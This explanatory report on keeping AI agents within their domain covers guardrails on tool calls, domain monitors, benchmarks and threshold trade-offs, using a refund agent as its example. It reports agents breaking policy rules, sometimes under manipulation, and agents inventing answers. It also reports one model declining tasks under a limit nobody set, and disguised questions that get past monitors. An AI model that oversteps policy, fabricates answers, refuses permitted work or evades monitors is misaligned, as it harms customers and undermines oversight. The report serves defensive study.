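Before the €64 refund goes through, the software makes six checks:

1. *Form.* The call must name one of the agent's three tools and supply the right kinds of value.
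2. *Identity.* The software takes the customer's account from the login. If it relied on an account number from the chat, a customer could type someone else's.
3. *Ownership.* The software looks up order 48213 and confirms that the same account placed it.
4. *Amount.* Item 2 cost €64 and arrived 12 days ago, and the retailer hasn't refunded it yet. The account has received €90 in refunds in the past 30 days, so this one would bring the total to €154, which is within the €200 limit.
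5. *Earlier steps.* The refund is above €50, so the carrier must already have scanned the return parcel. The software checks the carrier's data, whatever the customer or the model may have written about it.
6. *Approval.* The software shows the customer a fixed message with the item, the amount and the card, and waits for a click on "Confirm".

The last check lets the customer correct a misunderstanding. If she wanted a larger jacket, she can decline the refund. A retailer that also wants staff to approve certain refunds could have the software hold those calls until staff decide.

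If the carrier has not scanned the parcel, the software rejects the call and returns the reason. The agent can then explain to the customer how to send the jacket back.

The software has to check a refund against the limit and record it as a single operation. Suppose an account has €100 left under its limit and the agent issues two €80 refunds at almost the same moment. If the software checks both before it records either, both will pass. The agent may also repeat a call when the payment service is slow to respond, which will issue the refund twice unless the software detects the repeat. Payment software has standard solutions to both problems.

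The checks also work only if every payment passes through them, which security engineers call *complete mediation*. If the agent had a password for the payment database, it could enter a refund there without passing the checks.

### What the checks achieved in tests

Hong and colleagues call checks like these *symbolic guardrails* because software applies explicit rules. They contrast these checks with *neural guardrails*, in which a second model judges the agent's actions and may be wrong.

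The researchers examined the policies of three agents to find out how many rules such checks can enforce. Software could enforce 42 of 51 rules for an airline's customer service agent from the benchmark τ²-Bench, 17 of 18 for a voice assistant in a car, and 34 of 57 for an assistant that works with medical records. Together, that is 93 of 126 rules, the 74% mentioned earlier. The medical benchmark had no safety policy of its own, so the researchers used language models to write one. Without that policy, software could enforce 86% of the rules. Only a few rules needed more than simple checks, including one that blocked all other tools until users had proved who they were.

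The researchers then ran the agents with and without the checks. In both cases the agents had the full policy in their instructions.

| Agent | Model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
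| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, the violation rate fell to zero in every test. This was by design, since the software rejected every call that would have broken a rule it enforced. The rate does not cover rules that software cannot enforce.

The effect on task success is more informative, because the checks might have made the agents less useful. The gains for the car and medical assistants were too large to be explained by chance, but GPT-5's gain on the airline test was only one extra task out of 50. Based on records of the runs, the researchers suggest that rejecting a call helps because the error message names the broken rule, so the agent can try a permitted alternative instead of finishing with the wrong result.

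Better models break fewer rules, as the two airline rows show, and models newer than GPT-5 probably break even fewer. But violations may be more common when a user tries to cause them. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical assistant, GPT-5 without checks broke an enforceable rule in 62% of 50 tasks. A simple check adds little overhead, so it can be worthwhile even if the model rarely breaks a rule.

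Narrower tools also reduced rule-breaking. The medical assistant broke rules in 39% of ordinary tasks when it had two general tools for sending web requests, and in 23% when eight specific tools replaced them. It also completed fewer tasks with the specific tools, 59% instead of 64%, but adding the checks raised the completion rate to 67%.

In the experiment, the airline agent passed the customer's ID to the software so that it could check who owned a ticket. This catches an agent that picks the wrong ticket, but it may not stop an impostor who supplies another customer's ID. A retailer copying this design could avoid that risk by taking the customer's identity from the login instead.

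Hong and colleagues separate domain-specific agents like these three from general-purpose agents because someone has to list the rules before software can enforce them. Their review of benchmarks showed that listing the rules is easier when an agent has a fixed job and few tools, although only five of the 25 benchmarks for such agents had verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. They conclude that general-purpose agents are still too risky for companies that cannot tolerate a single serious incident.

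### What Singapore asks companies to limit

In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks companies to set limits while they are still planning an agent. The authority launched this guidance in January 2026 and, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), added industry feedback and case studies on 20 May. It covers three kinds of limit:

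- *Tools and systems.* An agent should have only the tools and data it needs. A coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the web.
- *Autonomy.* For routine work, the company should give the agent a fixed procedure rather than let it plan every step.
- *Area of impact.* The company should be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline, and should run risky tasks, such as executing code, in an isolated environment.

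IMDA also advises giving each agent its own identity, linked to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. Its permissions should generally expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and should not exceed those of the person it acts for. When the refund agent chats with a customer, it should therefore see only that customer's orders. If it used an employee's login, it could see every customer's orders, and a persuasive message might be enough to make it reveal a stranger's address. IMDA acknowledges that current permission systems, which mostly use fixed roles, do not suit agents whose needs change from task to task.

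IMDA wants software to enforce the limits where possible. If a limit depends on something less reliable, such as an instruction to the model, the company should add monitoring or human review. IMDA also suggests human approval for irreversible actions, including payments. The retailer would save little work if staff had to approve every refund, but IMDA also describes systems in which people approve only payments above a set amount.

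In one case study, the automation company Dayos divided internal IT requests between its agent and its engineers by scoring each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. An engineer must approve the agent's proposal for another 30%, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

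Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, which is debatable. An engineer can reset a password again, but can't undo the disclosure if the agent has let an impostor read the account. The case study reports an annual saving of $121,000 in licence fees but no error rate, so it shows that a company can apply such limits but not how much harm they prevent.

### Harm that passes every check

The checks cannot detect when the agent uses a permitted tool for the wrong purpose. They would pass the compensation claim about a €40 item described earlier. Asking the customer for confirmation would not help, because she would accept a refund for something she intends to keep.

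One of the airline rules in Hong and colleagues' study raises the same problem. The agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and deciding what counts as asking requires interpretation. The researchers suggest that a company could replace the rule with a cruder one, which blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce that, but a customer who asks by writing "I want something for my wasted day" would get nothing.

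The amount limit caps the loss even when the agent misreads the purpose. In the earlier calculation, the domain monitor missed 80 in every 10,000 requests (0.8%), and nobody knew how often the agent would mishandle them. The retailer can still calculate, without testing any of those requests, that it would lose €16,000 if each of the 80 led to the largest refund an account can receive in 30 days.

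Calls that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Refunds of up to €50 need no parcel scan, so one account can collect four of them in 30 days without returning anything. A fraudster with 500 accounts could take €100,000, and every call would pass the permission checks. The retailer could cap the agent's total refunds per day and have staff take over once the agent reaches the cap.

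A refund agent can also expose personal information. Suppose a woman's violent former partner still knows her password. He logs in and asks the agent where her last parcel went. The agent is allowed to search orders and to reply, but by doing both it reveals her new address. It doesn't need the address to make a refund, so the software could remove it from the search results before the model receives them.

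Both remedies depend on someone thinking of the combination in advance. Three tools allow nine ordered pairs of calls, while forty allow 1,600 pairs and 64,000 sequences of three, without counting the different arguments each call can take.

An agent can also do harm without calling a tool. If the refund agent wrongly tells a customer that he has 60 days to return a coat, he may wait until day 45, when the software will correctly reject the refund. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. They say that symbolic checks cannot enforce rules against unsupported statements or rules about tone. Software can insert the returns policy word for word when a customer asks about deadlines, but this helps only with questions that the retailer expected.

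### Command lines and browsers

Checks on arguments are least useful for broad tools. A command line, for example, takes a single text argument that is itself a small program. The software can confirm that the argument is text, but no checker can predict what every possible program will do.

Approving particular commands also leaves gaps. IMDA describes Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, in which a developer can permanently approve a command that fetches documentation from a website. A later command may begin the same way but then write an unexpected file. If the software compared only the beginning, it would run the whole command without asking again. CodeBuddy can request new approval when it detects a suspicious command, but it may miss some.

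Similarly, software can check where an agent clicks in a browser, but the click's effect depends on the page, as with the "Continue" button.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) classifies agents by what they can do, such as making payments or running code, because one tool can allow many different actions and several tools can allow the same one. If a company removes an agent's email tool, for example, the agent may still be able to send email through a webmail page in its browser.

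The company can instead limit what the agent can reach. A coding agent can work on a copy of the software with no network connection and no customer data, and a browser agent can use an account with no saved payment card. With these limits, even a badly chosen command does little damage. But the agent's code is meant for the company's real systems, so someone has to check it before it goes live.

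## Recognising out-of-domain requests in ordinary language

The checks on tool calls limit what the refund agent can do, but they don't determine which conversations it should take on. That depends on what the customer wants, which a domain monitor has to infer from ordinary language.

### Five requests to the refund agent

The retailer's items in the table all cost less than €50 and arrived last week, so the exact checks on price and date would pass.

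| Message | Inside the domain? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Please refund the scarf that came on Monday. I haven't worn it." | Yes | The customer wants money back for a delivered item |
| "Can you explain enzymes? I have a biology test tomorrow." | No | It has nothing to do with an order |
| "Refund the scarf, and send my other parcel to my new address." | Half | The record allows the refund but excludes address changes |
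| "Another shop won't refund my boots. Can you write them a letter?" | No | The topic is refunds, but writing letters isn't the agent's job |
| "Please refund the walking boots. Nobody has worn them." | It depends | The customer later mentions that she is using her late husband's account |

Exclusions override allowed types in the retailer's record, so the message about the scarf and the new address goes to staff, although the agent could have made the refund. The retailer could let the agent handle the refund, but then the monitor would have to split messages correctly. The two requests may also be connected. Someone who has broken into an account may well want a parcel sent to a new address, so there is reason for a person to look at the refund too.

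A monitor that only recognises topics would allow the request for a letter. The letter would probably do no harm, but nobody has tested the agent on writing one.

Nothing in the message about the walking boots shows that it is out of domain, and another customer could send the same words about her own order. The monitor therefore has to reassess the conversation after each message. Even then, it can only respond to what the customer chooses to mention.

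Written driving domains can be just as unclear. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum compared the published descriptions of ten commercial driving systems and found that some excluded "rain" and others "heavy rain", while several excluded "sharp" curves without giving an angle. The researchers then judged 1,500 road images against the 11 written conditions of one system, openpilot. To settle their disagreements, they had to meet, agree on extra rules and go through all the images again. One image showed a hiking trail, which broke none of the written conditions, although nobody could have meant the system to drive there.

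The retailer will also need extra rules of this kind. Each time its staff settle a dispute over a message, they can add the message to the record as an example for the next reader and the monitor.

### What OffTopicEval measured

The simplest monitor is the agent itself. The retailer describes the job in the agent's instructions and relies on the model to decline all other requests. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, September 2025) benchmarks how well models do this.

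The researchers created 21 agents, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each was a language model with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. The prompt set out the agent's role, what it should and shouldn't do, how to resist manipulation and what to reply to an out-of-domain request, with some examples. The agents then received three kinds of question:

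- *In-domain questions.* GPT-5 wrote 50 for each agent. Three people checked them and replaced any that they did not all consider in-domain.
- *Plain out-of-domain questions.* These were 3,351 factual multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Every agent received the same ones.
- *Disguised out-of-domain questions.* A language model rewrote the exam questions to look like part of each agent's job, while still asking for the same answer.

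The table gives the September 2025 results in English for a larger and a smaller model from each family. "Accepted" is the share of in-domain questions that the agent took on, and "refused" is the share of plain out-of-domain questions that it turned away. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Larger model | Accepted | Refused | Smaller model | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
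| Claude | Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| GPT | GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS | 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 20B | 98.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 30B | 84.6% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3 | 3.3, 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 3.1, 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3 | 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 12B | 93.3% | 39.4% |
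| Phi-4 | 15B | 95.1% | 83.7% | mini, 4B | 67.2% | 35.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral, 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | Ministral, 8B | 75.0% | 70.1% |

The best models were already good at recognising out-of-domain requests in 2025, but they made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.1 had a false alarm rate of 0.2% and a miss rate of 4.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a false alarm rate of 5.2% and a miss rate of 0.1%. Some smaller models hardly stayed within a domain. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered more than nine out of ten exam questions that it should have refused.

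Letting a model reason before answering did not reliably increase refusals. On average, the Qwen-3 models refused 74% of the plain out-of-domain questions without reasoning and 50% with it, although the 30B model improved from 82% to 99.5%. Refusal rates also varied by language. Gemma-3 27B refused 94% of these questions in English but only 50% in Chinese, so the retailer shouldn't assume that a test result in English also holds for German.

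Most of the open models refused far fewer of the disguised questions, often fewer than half. GPT-5 also did clearly worse on them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to do well. Answering one disguised question could also make a model less likely to refuse later questions. After the human-resources agent built on Llama-3.3 had answered one, its refusal rate for plain out-of-domain questions fell from 99.6% to 53%. In the same experiment, the refusal rates of Gemma-3 27B and Mistral 24B for plain questions barely changed.

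These scores are weak evidence of how well the harder messages to the refund agent would be classified. An exam question sent to a banking assistant is as easy to recognise as out of domain as the question about enzymes. The in-domain questions were also easy to classify, because the checkers had removed any they disagreed about. The benchmark therefore included few borderline requests apart from the disguised questions.

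### Two changes to the prompt

Lei and colleagues suspected that a user's message weakens the model's attention to its system prompt because the message comes last. They tried two remedies that each add a short instruction after the message. *P-ground* tells the model to disregard the text above, concentrate on the system prompt and then respond. *Q-ground* tells it to restate the request in its shortest form and respond to that, which can remove wording that disguises the request.

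The study compares results using a combined score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for in-domain questions and the average refusal rate for plain and disguised out-of-domain questions. A harmonic mean is low if either rate is low, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. The scores below are for English and also date from September 2025.

| Model | No remedy | Q-ground | P-ground | In-domain acceptance: before, Q-ground, P-ground |
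|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.9 | 77.3 | 95.0 | 99.6%, 91.4%, 98.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 65.1 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 84.6%, 88.6%, 86.2% |
| Phi-4 15B | 71.9 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 95.1%, 90.8%, 84.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 81.0 | 84.6 | 88.7 | 73.1%, 76.3%, 79.7% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 63.9 | 57.5 | 51.2 | 73.7%, 92.7%, 37.1% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 | 99.1%, 98.4%, 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 | 96.7%, 81.9%, 56.6% |

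Adding one sentence removed most of the problem for Llama-3.3, with little downside. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more than 40% of the questions it should have answered, and in Hindi it reduced Mistral's acceptance rate from 67% to 19%. A retailer that tries either remedy should therefore measure both false alarms and misses, with its own model and in each language.

### Newer models and real messages

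Real messages can be much harder to sort than exam questions. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) tested monitors on 200 real queries to a cash-management chatbot at JPMorgan Chase, of which people had labelled 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic. In these July 2026 results, GPT-5.2 classified 72% correctly, below the 77% that a monitor would have scored by letting everything through.

GPT-5.2 caught only about two of the 46 off-topic queries, judging by the published accuracy and F1 score, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. In OffTopicEval, GPT-5 refused 98.4% of the plain out-of-domain questions. The two tests used different models and instructions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that high scores on exam questions don't carry over to messages near a real boundary. The evidence is thin because it comes from one chatbot and 46 off-topic queries. Another language model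 wrote GPT-5.2's instructions, and better ones might have helped.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether models can apply long written policies. Each model reads a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a policy averaging about 20 rules, and has to name exactly the rules the conversation broke. Some of the rules are *distractors*, which match the topic but not what happened. The second level adds exceptions, which can cancel another rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter. At the third level, the policy uses invented concepts, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

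GPT-5.5, the best of the ten general models tested, named exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. This is a strict standard, since a model that judged each of 20 independent rules correctly 97% of the time would get all 20 right in only 54% of cases. For the retailer, the drop at the second level matters more, because its record contains an exception (exclusions override allowed types) and a condition (larger refunds need a parcel scan). It is safer to ask the model one simple question at a time and let ordinary software combine the answers.

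A more capable model will not necessarily keep to its limits better. *ScopeBench* (2026), a September benchmark for security-testing agents, found that models with very similar capability differed significantly in how well they kept to the user's limits. A model may also follow a limit that nobody set. An unrelated November benchmark of cultural knowledge, also called *ScopeBench* (2026), reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 20.5% of the items in one task, typically saying that it was designed for software and technical work.

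### Questions on the topic that the agent cannot answer

A customer who has just received a refund may ask, "Which day will my bank show it?" The question is within the refund agent's domain, which includes earlier refunds, but the agent has no access to the bank's records. The agent should admit this, but a topic monitor cannot make it do so.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, July 2025) includes a test of such questions. In one case, an agent working in a simulated company asks a colleague, Huang Jie, for the list of people at a meeting. He asks which department organised it, and nothing the agent has seen contains the answer. DeepSeek's chat model told him it was Engineering. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised that it lacked the information and put the question to the user who had assigned the task.

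To make the test repeatable, the researchers saved everything the agent had seen up to the colleague's question and gave each model the same snapshot. The language model o4-mini wrote further questions to replace the colleague's and judged the responses. Depending on the model, the agent invented an answer or otherwise ignored the gap in its knowledge in 27% to 50% of responses. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o, 33% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

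These models are old, and current ones may do much better. The judge also agreed with people on only about 76% of a sample drawn from all the benchmark's tests. But the retailer can still check its own agent for the kind of failure the test identified. A wrong date for a bank transfer is a harm inside the domain, so it counts towards the agent's harm rate there, not the monitor's miss rate.

### A separate model call

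Instead of relying on the agent to refuse, a company can have another model call classify each message first. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, does this at its help desk for researchers who submit structures. As Chithari, Young and colleagues (2026) describe in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, the system works in four steps:

1. A user types a message into a public chat page, without logging in.
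2. A call to the language model GPT-4.1-mini classifies the message as on-topic or off-topic. Questions about submitting and checking structures, the archive's policies, data formats and methods of structural biology may pass, and so may greetings. Sales pitches, job applications and spam may not.
3. If the message passes, the system searches the archive's documents for relevant passages.
4. A second call to GPT-4.1-mini writes an answer from those passages. Its instructions tell it to admit when they are insufficient and to direct the user to the support team.

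The call that writes the answer also provides a second check, for on-topic questions that the documents don't cover. Chithari and colleagues give no miss rate or false alarm rate for either check, so the case shows that the design works in daily use but not how reliable it is. Both checks also use the same model, which may misread a message the same way twice.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) gives some rates for this kind of monitor. In August 2026, Rodrigues and Vas compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that they had trained on labelled examples. The test set, CLINC150, contains 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, such as asking for a bank balance, and 1,000 requests that fit none of them. Claude received the list of 150 kinds but no examples. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published scores.

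| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 14.4% | 41.9% |
| False alarm rate | About 3.5% | About 0.2% |
| Typical delay | 981 milliseconds | 2.4 milliseconds |
| Cost per 1,000 requests | $0.25 | No charge per request |

Claude caught many more of the out-of-scope requests, but it also stopped more than ten times as many legitimate ones. Part of its advantage may therefore come from how each system was set to balance the two errors. The retailer could easily afford Claude, at $25 per 100,000 messages, but customers might notice an extra second before each reply.

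A model that works from a written description is also easier to change. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the 150 kinds of request and tested it on the other half, it scored zero because it could only give answers it had learned. Claude scored about 94% on both halves when given the relevant list. If the retailer adds exchanges to its agent's domain, it can edit the description the same afternoon, though it still has to test the new version.

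One older approach trains a small classifier to read a description of the domain alongside the message. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off-topic, to train such classifiers. Lakara and colleagues instead trained a model for one chatbot, using 250 real queries and 250 artificial off-topic ones. To make the artificial queries realistic, a second model classified queries as real or artificial and explained its answers, and the system used those explanations to improve the next batch. The resulting monitor was 76% accurate on the 200 real queries. Its scores imply that it caught roughly half of the off-topic queries and wrongly stopped about 15% of the others. That catch rate is far better than GPT-5.2's two out of 46, but still too low for a good monitor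 of an agent that can spend money.

The retailer could also borrow a step from Hildebrandt and colleagues, who turned each written driving condition into a yes-or-no question for a language model. For the refund agent, one question might be "Does the customer want money back for an item?" and another "Does the customer mention an injury?" The answers would show staff which line of the record had triggered an alarm. However, if five questions each wrongly stopped 2% of in-domain requests, and these errors were independent, together they would stop almost 10%.

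### Distance from known requests

Another kind of monitor compares the embedding of a new message, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the embeddings of messages that the retailer already knows to be inside the domain. Each embedding can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a message far from all the known points is probably about something else.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a simple way to recognise out-of-domain requests, used in an assistant that answers questions from railway documents. The software computes the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the question and each retrieved passage, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the average is below 0.3, the assistant rejects the question. This check is easy to build, but it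 may reject a reasonable question because the search found poor passages.

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, draw the boundary more carefully:

1. A small model turns each known request into 384 numbers.
2. For each kind of request, software divides these points into two clusters, since people can ask for the same thing in quite different words, and finds the centre of each.
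3. It gives each cluster a radius r = μ + λσ, where μ is the average distance of the known requests from the centre, σ is their standard deviation and λ sets how generous the boundary is.
4. For a new message, it divides the distance to each centre by that cluster's radius. If the smallest result is 1 or less, the message lies within at least one cluster and passes. Otherwise the monitor rejects it.

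Suppose the messages in a cluster of refund requests have an average distance of 20 from its centre, with a standard deviation of 2. With λ = 0.5, the radius is 21, and a message at a distance of 21.5 fails unless another cluster includes it. With λ = 1, the radius is 22, and the same message passes.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by treating some kinds of request in a data set as known and the rest as out of scope. On banking questions, its F1 score for out-of-scope requests was 94.0% when a quarter of the kinds were known and 86.5% when three-quarters were. On programming questions, it fell from 94.5% to 75.6%. They attribute such falls to growing overlap in meaning between known and unknown requests. The scores probably also fell because out-of-scope requests became rarer, which lowers F1 even if the miss rate and false alarm rate stay the same.

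The method is fast and needs no large model, but similarity in meaning is a poor guide to whether the agent should handle a request. The request for a letter to another shop is about boots and refunds, so it may fall in the middle of a cluster. Like a domain derived from old chats, the clusters would also accept compensation claims and might reject rare but valid requests, unless the retailer corrected the examples first.

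### Reading the model's internal features

The third kind of monitor uses the internal activity of a language model as the model processes the message. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. These numbers are hard to interpret individually, so researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks the list into a few active *features* out of many thousands. People can often label these features, for example as "acquisitions and financial transactions".

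Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, published in May a monitor that learns which features tend to follow one another. It needs only in-domain examples:

1. The model reads a text, and sparse autoencoders find the active features in each layer.
2. Software averages the features over the whole text, discards those that are common in all kinds of text and keeps the ten strongest in each layer.
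3. Over all the in-domain examples, it counts how often feature i in one layer occurs together with feature j in the next.
4. From these counts it estimates the probability of each transition.
5. For a new text, it averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A high score means that the text produced unusual transitions and may be out of domain.

The estimate in step 4 is

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

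where C(i, j) is the count for the pair, N(i) is the total for all pairs that start with i, and D is the number of possible features, about 16,000. The small constant α prevents a transition that never occurred in the examples from getting a probability of zero. A transition with a probability of 0.4 contributes 0.9 to the average, and one with a probability of 0.0001 contributes 9.2.

Shaheen and Mendelson tried this on two open models from 2024, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. They reported the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of out-of-domain texts. With discussion-group posts as the domain, the smaller model's rate was 3% when the out-of-domain texts were sentence pairs from a reasoning test and 62% when they were film reviews. With one section of news stories as the domain and the other three outside it, the smaller model's rate ranged from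 3% to 51%, and the method beat a rival that requires training a second copy of the language model.

The method largely failed on CLINC150, with a false alarm rate of 83% for the smaller model and 48% for the larger one. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the 150 kinds of request are more finely divided than the features, so many different requests activate much the same features. The features may well also be too coarse to distinguish a refund from compensation.

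Some of the monitor's apparent errors involved stories with debatable labels, which an editor could have put in either section. When the domain was business news, the technology stories it accepted most readily included one about Intel's rising profits. The business stories it accepted as technology news included one about Microsoft's messaging software.

This monitor needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a model usually don't have. The retailer could run a small open model just for monitoring, but that model might process a message differently from the agent. Shaheen and Mendelson also warn that false rejections may affect some groups of users more than others. They recommend using representative traffic to set the threshold and combining the monitor with other safeguards.

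### Unfamiliar and out of domain

Distances and feature transitions indicate whether a message resembles certain examples. Researchers call an input that does not resemble a system's training data *out-of-distribution*. Being out-of-distribution is different from being outside the written domain, although the two often coincide.

| | Inside the written domain | Outside the written domain |
|---|---|---|
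| Similar to past examples | "Please refund the scarf" | A compensation claim, which fills many old chats |
| Unlike past examples | A refund request in a strong Bavarian dialect | A request to value an antique clock |

The biology question may be unlike anything in the retailer's old chats, but the language model behind the refund agent was trained on an enormous range of text that covers such questions, so it will probably answer well. A subject's presence in the training text, or the model's confidence in an answer, therefore doesn't show whether the retailer has authorised the agent to deal with that subject.

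Unfamiliarity is still a useful warning, because the agent is more likely to misunderstand a message unlike those in its tests, so the retailer might send the Bavarian request to staff. But it should record the request as unfamiliar but inside the domain, and add dialect to its tests. If it recorded the request as out of domain, it could keep turning away the same group of customers without noticing that its agent served them badly.

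### Where to set the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the refund agent receives 100,000 requests a month and 4% of them are out of domain. A monitor with a 20% miss rate catches 3,200 of the 4,000 out-of-domain requests. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also stops 4,800 of the 96,000 in-domain requests. Only 40% of its alarms are correct, even though it classifies more than 94% of all requests correctly.

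The table compares this setting with a stricter and a looser one for the same monitor.

| Setting | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Missed requests | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 15% | 200 | 3,800 | 14,400 | 21% |
| Middle | 20% | 5% | 800 | 3,200 | 4,800 | 40% |
| Loose | 40% | 1% | 1,600 | 2,400 | 960 | 71% |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches 600 more out-of-domain requests and adds 9,600 false alarms, or 16 for each extra catch. If a needless handover costs the retailer €4 in staff time, each extra catch costs €64. The strict setting is therefore worth paying for only if a missed request does more than €64 of harm on average. By the same calculation, moving from the loose setting to the middle one costs about €19 per extra catch. Missed requests can make up most of the agent's total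 risk, so the strict setting may be worth its cost, but the retailer can't tell without estimating the harm they do.

The share of correct alarms also depends on how common out-of-domain requests are. If they made up 1% of traffic, the middle setting would produce 800 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so only 14% would be correct. Out-of-domain requests are usually much more common in benchmarks. They made up 23% of queries in the JPMorgan test and 18% in CLINC150, so a monitor's alarms will look more trustworthy in these tests than in the retailer's chat window.

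The retailer could make false alarms less disruptive by using two thresholds. Messages with low scores would go to the agent and those with high scores to staff. For those in between, the software could ask the customer to choose between "money back for an item", "a different size" and "something else". This would settle where to send the message about the jacket that was too small, because the customer knows what she wants. The question wouldn't stop someone who deliberately picks the wrong answer, so the limits on payments would still be necessary.

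A second monitor can also lower the miss rate. If two monitors each missed 20% of out-of-domain requests, and their errors were independent, both would miss 4%. But an alarm from either would stop the request, so if each had a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate would be nearly 10%. In practice, both monitors are likely to miss the same difficult messages. If they missed exactly the same ones, the second would add false alarms without catching any more out-of-domain requests. The retailer should therefore measure the pair together, and can gain more from monitors that work in different ways.

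Measuring the miss rate takes a lot of work, because the misses are mixed in with the requests that correctly passed. At the middle setting, 92,000 requests a month reach the agent, and 800 of them are out of domain. Staff would have to read about 11,500 randomly chosen chats to find 100 misses. They could find them sooner by sampling more heavily from messages that scored just below the threshold, but they would need to correct for this when calculating the rate.

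The readers make mistakes too. If they wrongly marked just 1% of the 91,200 in-domain requests that passed, they would report 912 false misses on top of the 800 real ones, and the miss rate would appear to be about 35% instead of 20%. A second reader could correct slips by checking every suspected miss. Where the two readers disagree because the record is unclear, the retailer has to decide what the line means before anyone can calculate a reliable miss rate.

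## Leaving the domain in the middle of a task

The refund agent can leave its domain a few steps after a domain monitor has correctly let a request through. A monitor that checks only the customer's messages will miss many of these exits.

### How a task leaves the domain

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a €45 kettle that arrived last week. The request is inside the domain, but the task may leave it in any of these ways:

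- *A document brings in a new matter.* The agent opens the delivery record and finds a courier's note that the customer cut her hand on the broken box. The retailer excludes injuries from the domain, but she never mentioned this one in the chat.
- *A tool returns an unexpected state.* The refund function answers that the payment is "pending review", a reply that never came up in the engineers' tests.
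- *The customer widens the goal.* Once she has her refund, she asks what the shop will pay for the morning she lost.
- *The agent adds a sub-task.* The refund fails because her card has expired, so the agent asks for her bank details to pay her another way. Changes to payment details are outside the domain, and she hadn't asked for one.

A chat that starts at 19:50 can also leave the domain by lasting until 20:00, when the staff go home. This time is known in advance, just as a car's map shows where the motorway ends, so the software could stop accepting new chats at 19:30.

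The monitor would receive the question about the lost morning. To catch the other exits, it also has to check what the tools return and what the agent is about to do, and judge each time whether the task is still inside the domain. This is easier in a car. In the automated parking system described in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025), most conditions have a unit and limits, such as visibility in metres for fog, and the software recomputes its confidence in the obstacle detector from current readings. The retailer's software can recheck the clock and the account's refund total at every step, but deciding whether a chat has turned into a compensation claim requires interpreting the conversation again.

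### The effect of length

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to leave. If each step carries an independent chance e of an exit that nobody notices, the chance of at least one in n steps is

1 − (1 − e)^n

If an agent has a 0.5% chance of leaving its domain at each step (e = 0.5%), it will leave during about 22% of 50-step tasks. If it doesn't return, all its later steps are also outside the domain, so the share of steps outside is much higher than 0.5%.

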